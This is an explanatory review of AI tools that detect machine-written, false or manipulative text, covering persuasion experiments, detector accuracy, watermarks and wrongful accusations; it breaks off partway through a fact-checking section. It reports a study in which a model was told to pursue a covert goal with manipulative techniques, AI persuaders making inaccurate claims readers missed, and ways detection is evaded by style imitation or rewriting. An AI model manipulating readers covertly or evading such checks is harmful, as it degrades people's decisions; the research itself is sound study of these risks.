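# AI systems that detect deceptive or persuasive AI-written text, and how far they can protect readers

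## What these systems do and what protecting a reader requires

AI text detectors examine a piece of writing and report on it to the reader or to the platform that carries it. One detector may report that a machine probably wrote an email, another that an article contains a false claim, and another that a sales message exploits its reader's fears. Hundreds of millions of people deal with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts.

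The *generator* is the AI system that writes the text, and the *detector* is the AI system that examines it. The *reader* is the person whose beliefs and decisions the text may affect, and who usually has little time to check anything. Often a person or firm uses the generator for a purpose, and this *operator* can change what the generator produces once a detector starts to catch it.

A detector may be used to judge whether a machine wrote a text, whether the text is false or misleading, or whether it is manipulative. Detecting machine authorship relies on traces in the wording. Judging truth requires facts from outside the text, and judging manipulation requires some view of which ways of changing someone's mind are fair. A detector can therefore be excellent at one of these tasks and useless for the other two.

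### Four test texts

Four invented texts help to keep the questions apart.

- The health leaflet: a clinic has a chatbot write a page on high blood pressure. A nurse checks it, and everything in it is correct.
- The lie: on election day a man posts in a neighbourhood group that the polling station has closed early. He knows that it is open. He typed every word himself.
- The true-sentence article: a news site reports that three cyclists had accidents on a street in the six months after the council painted a bike lane there. That is true. The article leaves out that nine cyclists had accidents there in the six months before, and most readers come away thinking that the lane made the street more dangerous.
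- The charity appeal: a letter describes one hungry child, truthfully and in painful detail, explains what ten pounds will buy, and asks for ten pounds.

A perfect detector of machine authorship flags an honest leaflet written by AI and misses a lie written by a person, which is the opposite of what a reader needs to avoid being misled. A fact-checker that checks each sentence separately catches the lie but misses an article that misleads using only true sentences. A tool that treats strong emotion as a sign of manipulation flags an honest but emotional charity appeal.

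### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and misleading text

*Persuasion* here means any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by open and honest argument. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word in this wide sense in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that other writers reserve it for rational argument. The wide sense is more useful for detection, because one can establish that a text is meant to change the reader's mind before deciding whether it does so fairly.

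*Manipulation* is persuasion that hides its aim or bypasses the person's own judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulative text as text that exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the reader's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface that shows users the manipulative tactics in a model's replies, makes nearly the same distinction between reasons that a person can consciously weigh and influence that often works covertly.

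The boundaries of manipulation are unclear, and philosophers have debated them for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in 2026) sorts the main accounts. One defines manipulation as hidden influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and nagging is a standard example of manipulation. Another defines it as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, that covers little beyond hypnosis and (imaginary) subliminal advertising, but a looser reading covers any influence that is not an argument, including graphic pictures of a smoker's lungs and dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers instead treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which accounts for the nagging teenager but not for someone who uses quiet trickery.

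A more promising account of the charity appeal treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, attention fixed on something irrelevant, or an emotion that does not fit the situation. Pity for a hungry child does fit the situation, so on this account the letter is not manipulative. But if the child does not exist, or the fundraiser keeps the money, the same letter is manipulative. A detector that is given only the letter cannot tell these cases apart.

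The distinction is also "hard to sustain in practice," as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* finds no clear line in many cases either. Its example is the selective use of facts to support an argument, which is what the bike-lane article does.

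*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, and El-Sayed and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. It does not require a false statement. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression "paltering". They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information, and lying by commission, which is stating a falsehood. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, A believes that there is a board meeting on Wednesday but none on Thursday. A tells B that there is no meeting on Thursday so that B will conclude that there is none this week.

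The word "deliberately" makes this definition hard to use. Many definitions of deception rest on belief and intent, which are hard to apply to an AI system, and a detector can examine only the text, not the intentions behind it. The bike-lane article could be identical whether a campaigner deliberately left out the earlier figures or a tired reporter never asked for them. A more workable target is *misleading text*, meaning text that leaves an ordinary reader with a false belief, whether or not any sentence in it is false or anyone intended that effect.

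| Text | Did a machine write it? | Is it false or misleading? | Does it manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health leaflet | Yes | No | No |
| Lie | No | Yes, false | Yes, by deception |
| True-sentence article | Could be either | Yes, misleading | Yes, if the writer meant it to mislead |
| Charity appeal | Could be either | No | No, though it works partly on emotion |

### How persuasive AI-written text is

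The largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders suggests that readers would struggle to protect themselves, at least in text conversations, so they may need a detector.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments (the researchers publicly fixed their plans before collecting data) with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for the position, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

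| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them study the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group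 of persuaders.

When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). These are correlations across 13 conditions, so they do not prove that making more claims is what persuades people, but together with the effect of limiting the AI's length and speed, they make a fairly strong case.

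Participants could barely spot inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

This result gives reason to doubt that a manipulation detector will be enough. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. The AI's writing shifted opinions by roughly 13 points, though much of it may have been open argument that such a detector would have no reason to flag. Catching its false claims would take a fact-checking detector, which would have to check about three dozen claims in 15 minutes.

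The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not. The effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people outside a study will sit through 14 minutes of argument from a stranger. A friend or a family doctor might well be more persuasive than a debating champion.

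In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate manipulation from persuasion in general. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, they told the model to pursue a covert goal with specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the covert goal but did not direct it to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive. A control group got slanted information cards and no model. The model manipulated when told to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. They therefore distinguish harm in the process, where the attempt disrespects a person's ability to reason even if it fails, from harm in the outcome,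 where the person believes or does something that harms them. A detector that counts manipulative techniques measures the process, so it may be a poor guide to who is harmed by the outcome.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded more cautiously from the earlier experiments that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as people who are not experts. In one study they list, AI-written propaganda shifted readers by 21.2 points and real covert propaganda by 23. In another, on trivia questions, AI moved people's beliefs by 17 points and other humans moved them by 9. Hackenburg and colleagues' results now extend the comparison to experts in conversation. Outside the laboratory, however, Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than human manipulation. Getting a text in front of people often costs more than writing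 it. They also cite an estimate that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. If that estimate is roughly right, a tool that detected only AI authorship would miss nearly all the misleading posts.

In the research that Bengio and colleagues review, people who know a lot about AI or use it often were just as likely to be deceived as others. Labels that say "written by AI" have not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

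### Early proposals for AI protection

The idea of using one AI system to protect people from another predates most of this evidence. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading language model, lists several ways to prevent harm from persuasive AI. One is to build machine-learning systems that can distinguish manipulative from usefully informative content at scale, and to let individuals use them to filter what they read. Another is for society to ban manipulative systems or attach disclaimers to them. El-Sayed and colleagues later made the filtering idea more concrete by proposing to prompt a language model to classify manipulation or to train one for the task.

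Barnes estimated that the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth the size of the standard worry about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent AI persuasion would be possible early enough to matter separately, but called these numbers "very made-up".

Her essay also contains the best objection to her own proposal, although she does not connect the two. In one of her scenarios for dangerous persuasion, an assistant is so reliable on everyday matters that its user comes to trust it on everything else, lets it filter and summarise the news, and becomes locked in to the product. The protective filter would be nearly the same software as that assistant. She also feared that people who dread manipulation by somebody else's AI would shut out everything that does not match their ideology, and a personal filter would make that easy.

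### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 texts, 500 of which are misleading. It flags 90% of the misleading texts (its *detection rate*, or sensitivity) and 5% of the texts that are not misleading (its *false positive rate*).

The detector correctly flags 450 misleading texts and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 innocent texts, or 475, for a total of 925 flags. Its *precision*, the share of flagged texts that are misleading, is 450/925, or about 49%. A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a text is misleading from 5% to 49%, but a reader who assumes every flagged text is misleading will be wrong slightly more often than right.

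The cause is the rarity of misleading texts. If *p* is the share of misleading texts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same detector has a precision of about 95% on a test set in which half the texts are misleading. If only one text in a hundred is misleading, its precision drops to about 15%. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of misleading texts in the set.

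Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the example, the detector classifies 9,475 of the 10,000 texts correctly, or 94.75%, while a detector that never flags anything would score 95%.

Researchers also report two summary figures. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate and runs from 0 to 1. In the example it is about 0.63, and like precision it depends on the mix of texts. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector gives a random target text a higher score than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the mix, but it does not measure how many false alarms a reader will see in practice. That also depends on the threshold, the score at which the detector flags a text, and choosing it means deciding which mistakes are worse.

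All of these figures depend on knowing the right answer. There usually is one for whether a machine wrote a text, but whether the text is manipulative is a human judgement, and people disagree. *Kappa* measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement. When human judges reach only a low kappa with each other, a detector's high score against one judge's labels is weak evidence that it can detect manipulation.

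### From a correct flag to a protected reader

A detector could get every text right and protect nobody. Protection takes four things:

1. The detector is right about the text.
2. The reader notices the flag.
3. The reader's belief or action changes because of it.
4. Honest content does not lose as much as dishonest content.

Suppose a reader notices half of the 450 correct flags and changes their mind about a third of the texts those flags mark. A detector with a 90% detection rate would then have protected the reader from only 75 of the 500 misleading texts, or 15%. These fractions are illustrative, and only experiments with real readers can measure the true ones.

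By the same arithmetic, the 475 wrong flags lead the reader to disbelieve about 79 innocent texts. That is under 1% of the innocent texts, so the reader has become better at telling good from bad, but it is still more than the number of dishonest texts stopped. Whether the proportion or the count matters more depends on what the texts said. Disbelieving a true warning about a medicine may do far more harm than disbelieving an honest restaurant review.

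The fourth condition is also the easiest to fail without noticing. *Discernment* is how well a person tells true or honest content from false or manipulative content, and it is different from suspicion. A notice that makes readers trust everything a little less will look like a success in any study that shows people only lies. Given the four test texts, those readers would doubt the charity as much as the man who says that the polling station has closed. A detector could also correctly label the leaflet as machine-written, and a patient with high blood pressure who saw the label might then ignore accurate advice that a nurse had checked.

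## Telling whether a machine wrote the text

The three established methods of detecting machine-written text are classifiers trained on examples, tests of how probable the wording is, and watermarks added by the generator. In 2026, general-purpose language models also became good at detecting it when given only a prompt.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

Building a classifier is much like building a spam filter.

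1. The developers collect texts that people wrote, preferably before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.
2. They have many generators write texts of the same kind, length and subject.
3. They train a neural network to give the machine texts high scores and the human texts low ones.
4. They run the network on human texts that it did not see in training, and set the threshold so that it flags very few of them.

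The matching in step 2 matters because the network will learn any difference between the two sets of texts. If most of the human texts were novels and most of the machine texts were emails, it could score well just by telling novels from emails. Pangram is the commercial detector that does best in most recent tests. Its developers train it on human samples paired with closely matched machine texts, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). They also use "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the current version wrongly flags and training the next version on them.

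A classifier can be used without knowing which generator might have written a text. But it is trained on text from past generators, and Ambuj Tewari, a statistician at the University of Michigan, points out in The Scientist that its accuracy drops when new text differs much from its training examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained detectors on scientific abstracts that 23 versions of language models had rewritten. They set the thresholds to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites, but detectors trained only on older versions sometimes missed nearly all of a new version's rewrites.

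### Probability tests

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear in a text *x* gives *p*(*x*), the probability of the whole text. This number is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, log *p*(*x*), which is negative and closer to zero for more predictable text. Generators tend to choose probable words more consistently than people do, so the simplest test averages the log probability per word and flags the text as machine-written if the average is high.

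Plain human prose is also predictable, so this test often fails. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, instead compares the text with near copies of itself:

1. Compute log *p*(*x*) for the text.
2. Make many copies, each with a few words or phrases replaced by plausible alternatives.
3. Compute the log probability of each copy and take the average.
4. Subtract: score = log *p*(*x*) − average log *p* of the altered copies.

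A high score suggests a machine. A generator chose its words because the model rated them highly, so almost any substitution makes the text less probable. A person chose words for other reasons, and some substitutions will make that text more probable. Suppose a chatbot's paragraph and a person's paragraph both have a log probability of −250. The simple test cannot separate them. But if the altered copies average −280 for the chatbot's paragraph and −256 for the person's, the scores are 30 and 6. (These numbers are invented.)

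Fast-DetectGPT saves time by drawing the alternatives directly from a model's predictions. Binoculars, another successor, is designed to handle text written from strange prompts. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe in the style of a shipping forecast, a test run without the prompt will rate the result as improbable, and therefore human. Binoculars uses two related models, such as Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, and divides that by how improbable the other model's predictions are, on average, at the same points in the text. Machine text gives a low ratio even when the subject is odd, because its words are about as improbable as a model's own predictions.

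These tests work best with access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. For most commercial generators, only the company has these probabilities, so testers substitute an open model. That may be one reason Nakajima and Mizuno got poor results from four free detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. At a 1% false positive rate, the four missed more than two-thirds of the rewritten abstracts from each of the 23 versions. A different threshold would not have made them accurate, because they were only modestly better than chance at ranking machine text above human text.

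Detectors can also mistake well-known human writing for machine text. Text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to the model, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane gave a detector a passage from her 2019 book, and it reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it. DetectGPT's subtraction would not obviously help, because changing the words of a memorised passage also makes it much less probable.

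Early detectors also wrongly flagged many samples by people writing in a second language, according to a Stanford study reported by Fortune (2023). This is probably because such writers use a smaller range of common words, which makes their text more predictable.

### Watermarks

With a watermark, the generator's developer plants the evidence in advance. In one common design it works like this:

1. Before choosing each word, the generator combines the preceding word with a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. The list changes from one position to the next. A share γ of the vocabulary is on it.
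2. The generator raises the probability of the favoured words a little, then picks a word in the usual way.
3. Later, somebody with the key recreates the lists and counts how many words of the text were on the favoured list at their position.

Ordinary text will contain favoured words at about the rate γ, by luck. The test asks how far the actual count *s*, in a text of *T* words, lies above that:

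z = (*s* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The fraction divides the excess over the expected count by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

In a 200-word text with γ = 0.5, chance would put about 100 words on the favoured lists, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the count is 130, z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. If each word of an unmarked text is like a fair coin toss, fewer than one such text in 50,000 would reach 130.

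A short message is much harder to judge. A 40-word text with the same share of favoured words contains 26 of them against an expected 20, so z is only 1.9. About 4% of unmarked texts would reach that count by chance. The method also works poorly where the wording is fixed, as in a quotation or a phone number, because the generator cannot favour anything without making a mistake.

The false positive rate of a watermark test can be calculated without calibrating the test on human texts. But the test requires the watermark's key, and it finds only text from generators whose developers add watermarks. Text without a watermark may come from a person or from another generator. Rewriting can also weaken the watermark. A detector for readers would therefore need the cooperation of every important developer, which is one reason some lawmakers have turned to requiring that AI-generated text be marked.

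### Asking a general-purpose model

Chatbots have become much better at judging who wrote a text when simply asked, an approach researchers dismissed until recently. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models released over about two years. Each model got one document and one prompt at a time, with no web access and no examples. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

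On the full set of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by machine. Of 9,687 trustworthy human documents in English, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. GPT-6.1 Sol was similarly accurate and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the firm has little to gain from a finding that general-purpose models match its product.

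Models may have seen these public test sets in training, but their accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after the training cutoffs than on the older fiction.

A prompted model can also give reasons and quote the passages behind them. By contrast, The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, describes his detector as essentially a black box. The prompted model's reasons are sometimes bad. In about one in ten of its explanations for human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed the text predated language models. When Opus made that argument about machine-written texts based on a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose dropped from 80% to 35%. But replacing every year with 2026 in 190 dated documents changed almost none of its verdicts,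 so Opus probably used the dates more to justify its verdicts than to reach them.

The same skill threatens honest writers' privacy. Desai and colleagues also asked models who had written human texts, and Fable 5.2 correctly identified the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. A reading assistant that can recognize human writing may also be able to identify the writer, even one with good reasons to stay anonymous.

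### How accurate the detectors are

Vendors advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on machine-written text and GPTZero claims 99.39% overall. Independent tests now partly support these claims, for some products and for text written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI with RoBERTa, a free detector. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four AI generators each write a matching set. They varied the score at which a text counts as AI-written, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on two detectors.

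The researchers proposed *policy caps* to compare detectors fairly. The user first chooses the largest share of human texts that a detector may wrongly flag as machine-written, say 0.5%. The researchers then set each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compare how much machine text each one misses.

| Detector | Human text flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI text missed, threshold 0.5 | AI text missed, 0.5% cap | AI text missed, 1% cap |
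|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

The ranges cover the four generators. GPTZero's 100% results from how it scores text. It wrongly flagged the same 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. It did well under a 1% cap. Schools would therefore reach opposite conclusions about GPTZero depending on whether they can tolerate one false accusation in 100 or only one in 200.

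Jabarian and Imas conclude that commercial detectors beat open-source ones. The RoBERTa result is weak evidence for this, because that detector dates from 2020 and was trained on output from GPT-2, which is several generations older than the models in the test. The failure of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on scientific abstracts is better evidence. The capped figures also make every detector look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring, which an ordinary user cannot do.

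Short texts are harder to classify. Among AI-written passages under 50 words, Pangram missed few in most categories, but it missed 22% of the news snippets by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44% of them. Those percentages appear to be based on about nine snippets, so they are rough. OriginalityAI would not score some of the short passages. Many social media posts and text messages are under 50 words, so readers would often want a verdict on texts for which the evidence is weakest.

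Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial products on text from newer generators. It also tested them on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, from 99 published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the text generated from a simple prompt. When the researchers showed the generator five passages by one author and asked it to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter of those of scientific writing.

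How much a reader can trust a detector's flags depends heavily on its false positive rate. Suppose 5% of the texts someone reads are machine-written and the detector catches 97% of them. If it also wrongly flags 4% of human-written texts, only about 56% of its flags are correct, but at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the figure is 99.8%. Authorship detection may be the only kind of detection whose flags can be nearly always correct when the target is fairly rare.

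Small tests cannot establish such low rates. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, published in May 2026 by the American writers' organisation, tested five tools on ten of the Guild's own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored every article as 0% AI, Originality.ai gave at most 1% and Grammarly at most 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ran from 5% to 76%, including 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai scored every article between 71% and 100%. Ten articles are enough to expose a tool that fails on all of them but too few to certify a good one, because a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of human articles would still have a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the ten.

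The Guild's test included no machine-written texts, so it didn't measure how often a detector misses them. A program that answered "human" every time would have got a perfect score. The Decoder makes the same point about Pangram and Originality.ai. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine texts, and neither made a mistake.

All these figures apply only to text written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Much real writing mixes the two, and whether it counts as machine-written depends on the definition. In one test set, Desai and colleagues counted text as machine-written even after the lightest machine edit, which changed about 2% of the words. Pangram would not count such text, because it applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. The researchers therefore left its verdicts on these texts out of the comparison.

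Products deal with this by offering a middle verdict such as "mixed", which brings its own errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled those essays "AI", but counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as flags raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test of Turnitin, a detector common in universities, on 81 sample essays. The results suggested that such tools may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use.

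A detector's result can also depend on which excerpt is tested. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer says somebody accused him of using AI because Pangram had rated a 300-word section of an old post 100% AI-written, with high confidence, though he says he wrote every word. When he entered the whole post, about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. It rated smaller pieces of the 300-word section human as well. He adds that the percentage is meant to be the share of the text that a machine wrote, but many people misread it as a degree of certainty.

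### Wrongly accused writers and fake detectors

A false flag may harm the writer much more than the reader. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client had rejected her after several detection tools flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it all herself, and the client attributes the decision to experience and fit. McGraw has since given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look more human.

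Marley Stevens, a student in Georgia, got a zero after Turnitin flagged her paper, according to Fast Company's *What happened after this college student's paper was falsely flagged*. She says she had used only Grammarly's standard spelling and grammar checks. The zero lowered her grade enough that she lost a scholarship, and the university put her on academic probation.

When a writer is accused of using AI, outsiders usually can't verify what happened, and this is much of the harm. A detector's score also gives the writer nothing specific to rebut. In May 2026, readers noticed that the detector Pangram rated one of the winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100% AI. The organisers later cleared the author of misconduct, and the story went on to win the overall prize.

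Institutions act on these scores. Nakajima and Mizuno report that one track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, so it is likely that few of the rejected authors wrote their papers without AI help.

Consulting several detectors and acting on any flag wrongly flags more human writing than relying on one. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts, 11.9% of the abstracts received at least one flag. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld and has seen many machine-written submissions, told NPR that editors should reject a suspect story without accusing the writer of using AI.

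Some supposed detectors do not detect anything. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP tested three tools, JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely, on human-written samples in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English. The tools flagged every sample, including passages from a Hungarian classic of 1916, and also flagged nonsense. They then offered to "humanise" the text for a fee, which was up to $9.99 at JustDone. JustDone and Refinely appeared to work without an internet connection, which suggests that their results were scripted.

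Pro-government influencers in Hungary used screenshots from JustDone to claim that AI had created an opposition campaign document. In this case, the misleading text came from the detector itself. Researchers call the wider danger the "liar's dividend", which means that once people know fakes are common, anyone can dismiss an authentic document as fake. A reader told only that "an AI detector" flagged something cannot tell whether the detector was Pangram or JustDone.

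### What the answer is worth to a reader

As the four test texts showed, even a perfect authorship detector flags the accurate leaflet and passes the lie written by a person. Judging the ideas separately from the prose, as Desai and colleagues do, would still flag the leaflet, because the chatbot supplied both. The leaflet is trustworthy because a nurse checked it, but its wording doesn't show that.

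Authorship could still be useful as indirect evidence if dishonest writers used machines much more than honest ones. Suppose 5% of articles on some subject are misleading, and machines wrote 30% of the misleading articles and 20% of the rest. Then knowing for certain that a machine wrote an article raises the chance that it is misleading from 5% to about 7%. These figures are made up, but the 20% is plausible. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that by September 2024 language models had modified the text of up to 22% of computer science papers. As more honest people write with AI, machine authorship becomes weaker evidence that a text is misleading.

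Flagging text as machine-written is much more useful when readers rely on a person having written it. They take a hotel review as evidence that somebody stayed at the hotel, a message from a new acquaintance on a dating site as evidence that a real person is there, and two hundred comments against a planning proposal as evidence that two hundred residents object. If one campaigner generated all the comments, they mislead even if every argument in them is sound. In these cases machine authorship is all or most of the deception, so a detector with very few false positives gives readers real protection. However, reviews, messages and comments are often short, which makes detection harder.

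In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling readers that AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. They ran a randomized experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message arguing for it and rated their support again. Few people have firm views on these policies, which included paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that it was a human policy expert, and told the third nothing about the author.

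The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The best estimate is that the AI label removed none of this effect, since support ended 0.11 points higher in the AI-label group than in the group with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, the label would have removed a little under a fifth of the effect. The label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

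Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, but they did not treat that as a reason to discount the argument. Older participants responded about 3 points less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written. Education, party and experience with AI did not change the label's effect.

The label's wording may have weakened its effect, because "expert AI model" sounds more like a recommendation than a warning. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers find such arguments credible whoever makes them. A label might have more effect when attached to an emotional personal story, where it matters whether the person exists.

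These readers may not have been wrong to ignore the label. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so anyone who discounted a message because a machine wrote it would have discounted accurate information.

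## Telling whether the text is false or misleading

To find out whether a text is true, a detector has to compare it with outside facts. AI fact-checkers do this by picking out the claims, searching for evidence and judging each claim against what they find. An older method that needs less computation skips the evidence and guesses from the text's style whether it is true.

### Guessing from style

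Developers train a style classifier much as they train an authorship classifier, but on true and false articles instead of human-written and machine-written ones. The method assumes that people who make things up write differently from people who don't.

This assumption is weak. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which stylistic features separated hyperpartisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but classified fake news poorly (0.46). Anyone can also restyle a false text without correcting its claims. When researchers had language models rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, the F1 of leading detectors fell by up to 38%. Detectors also flag real news as fake after a language model has paraphrased it, so such a detector might well flag the health leaflet.

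A general-purpose model asked to judge whether an article is true, without being given any evidence, can also become less accurate when the article's style is rewritten. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy on one set of news articles was about 37% after the more damaging rewrites and 59% after the milder ones. The model's stated confidence also became less reliable, so readers could not use it to decide which verdicts to ignore. The study could not rule out that odd rewrites would make the model worse at any task, not just at judging truth.

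Chen and Shu drew attention to AI-written misinformation as a separate problem in 2023. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) reported that methods designed for human-written fake news did significantly worse on the AI-written kind.

### The fact-checking pipeline

A typical AI fact-checker works in five steps.

1. It splits the text into separate claims.
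2. It chooses the claims that evidence could settle and sets aside opinions and predictions.
3. It searches for evidence on the web, in an archive or among published fact-checks.
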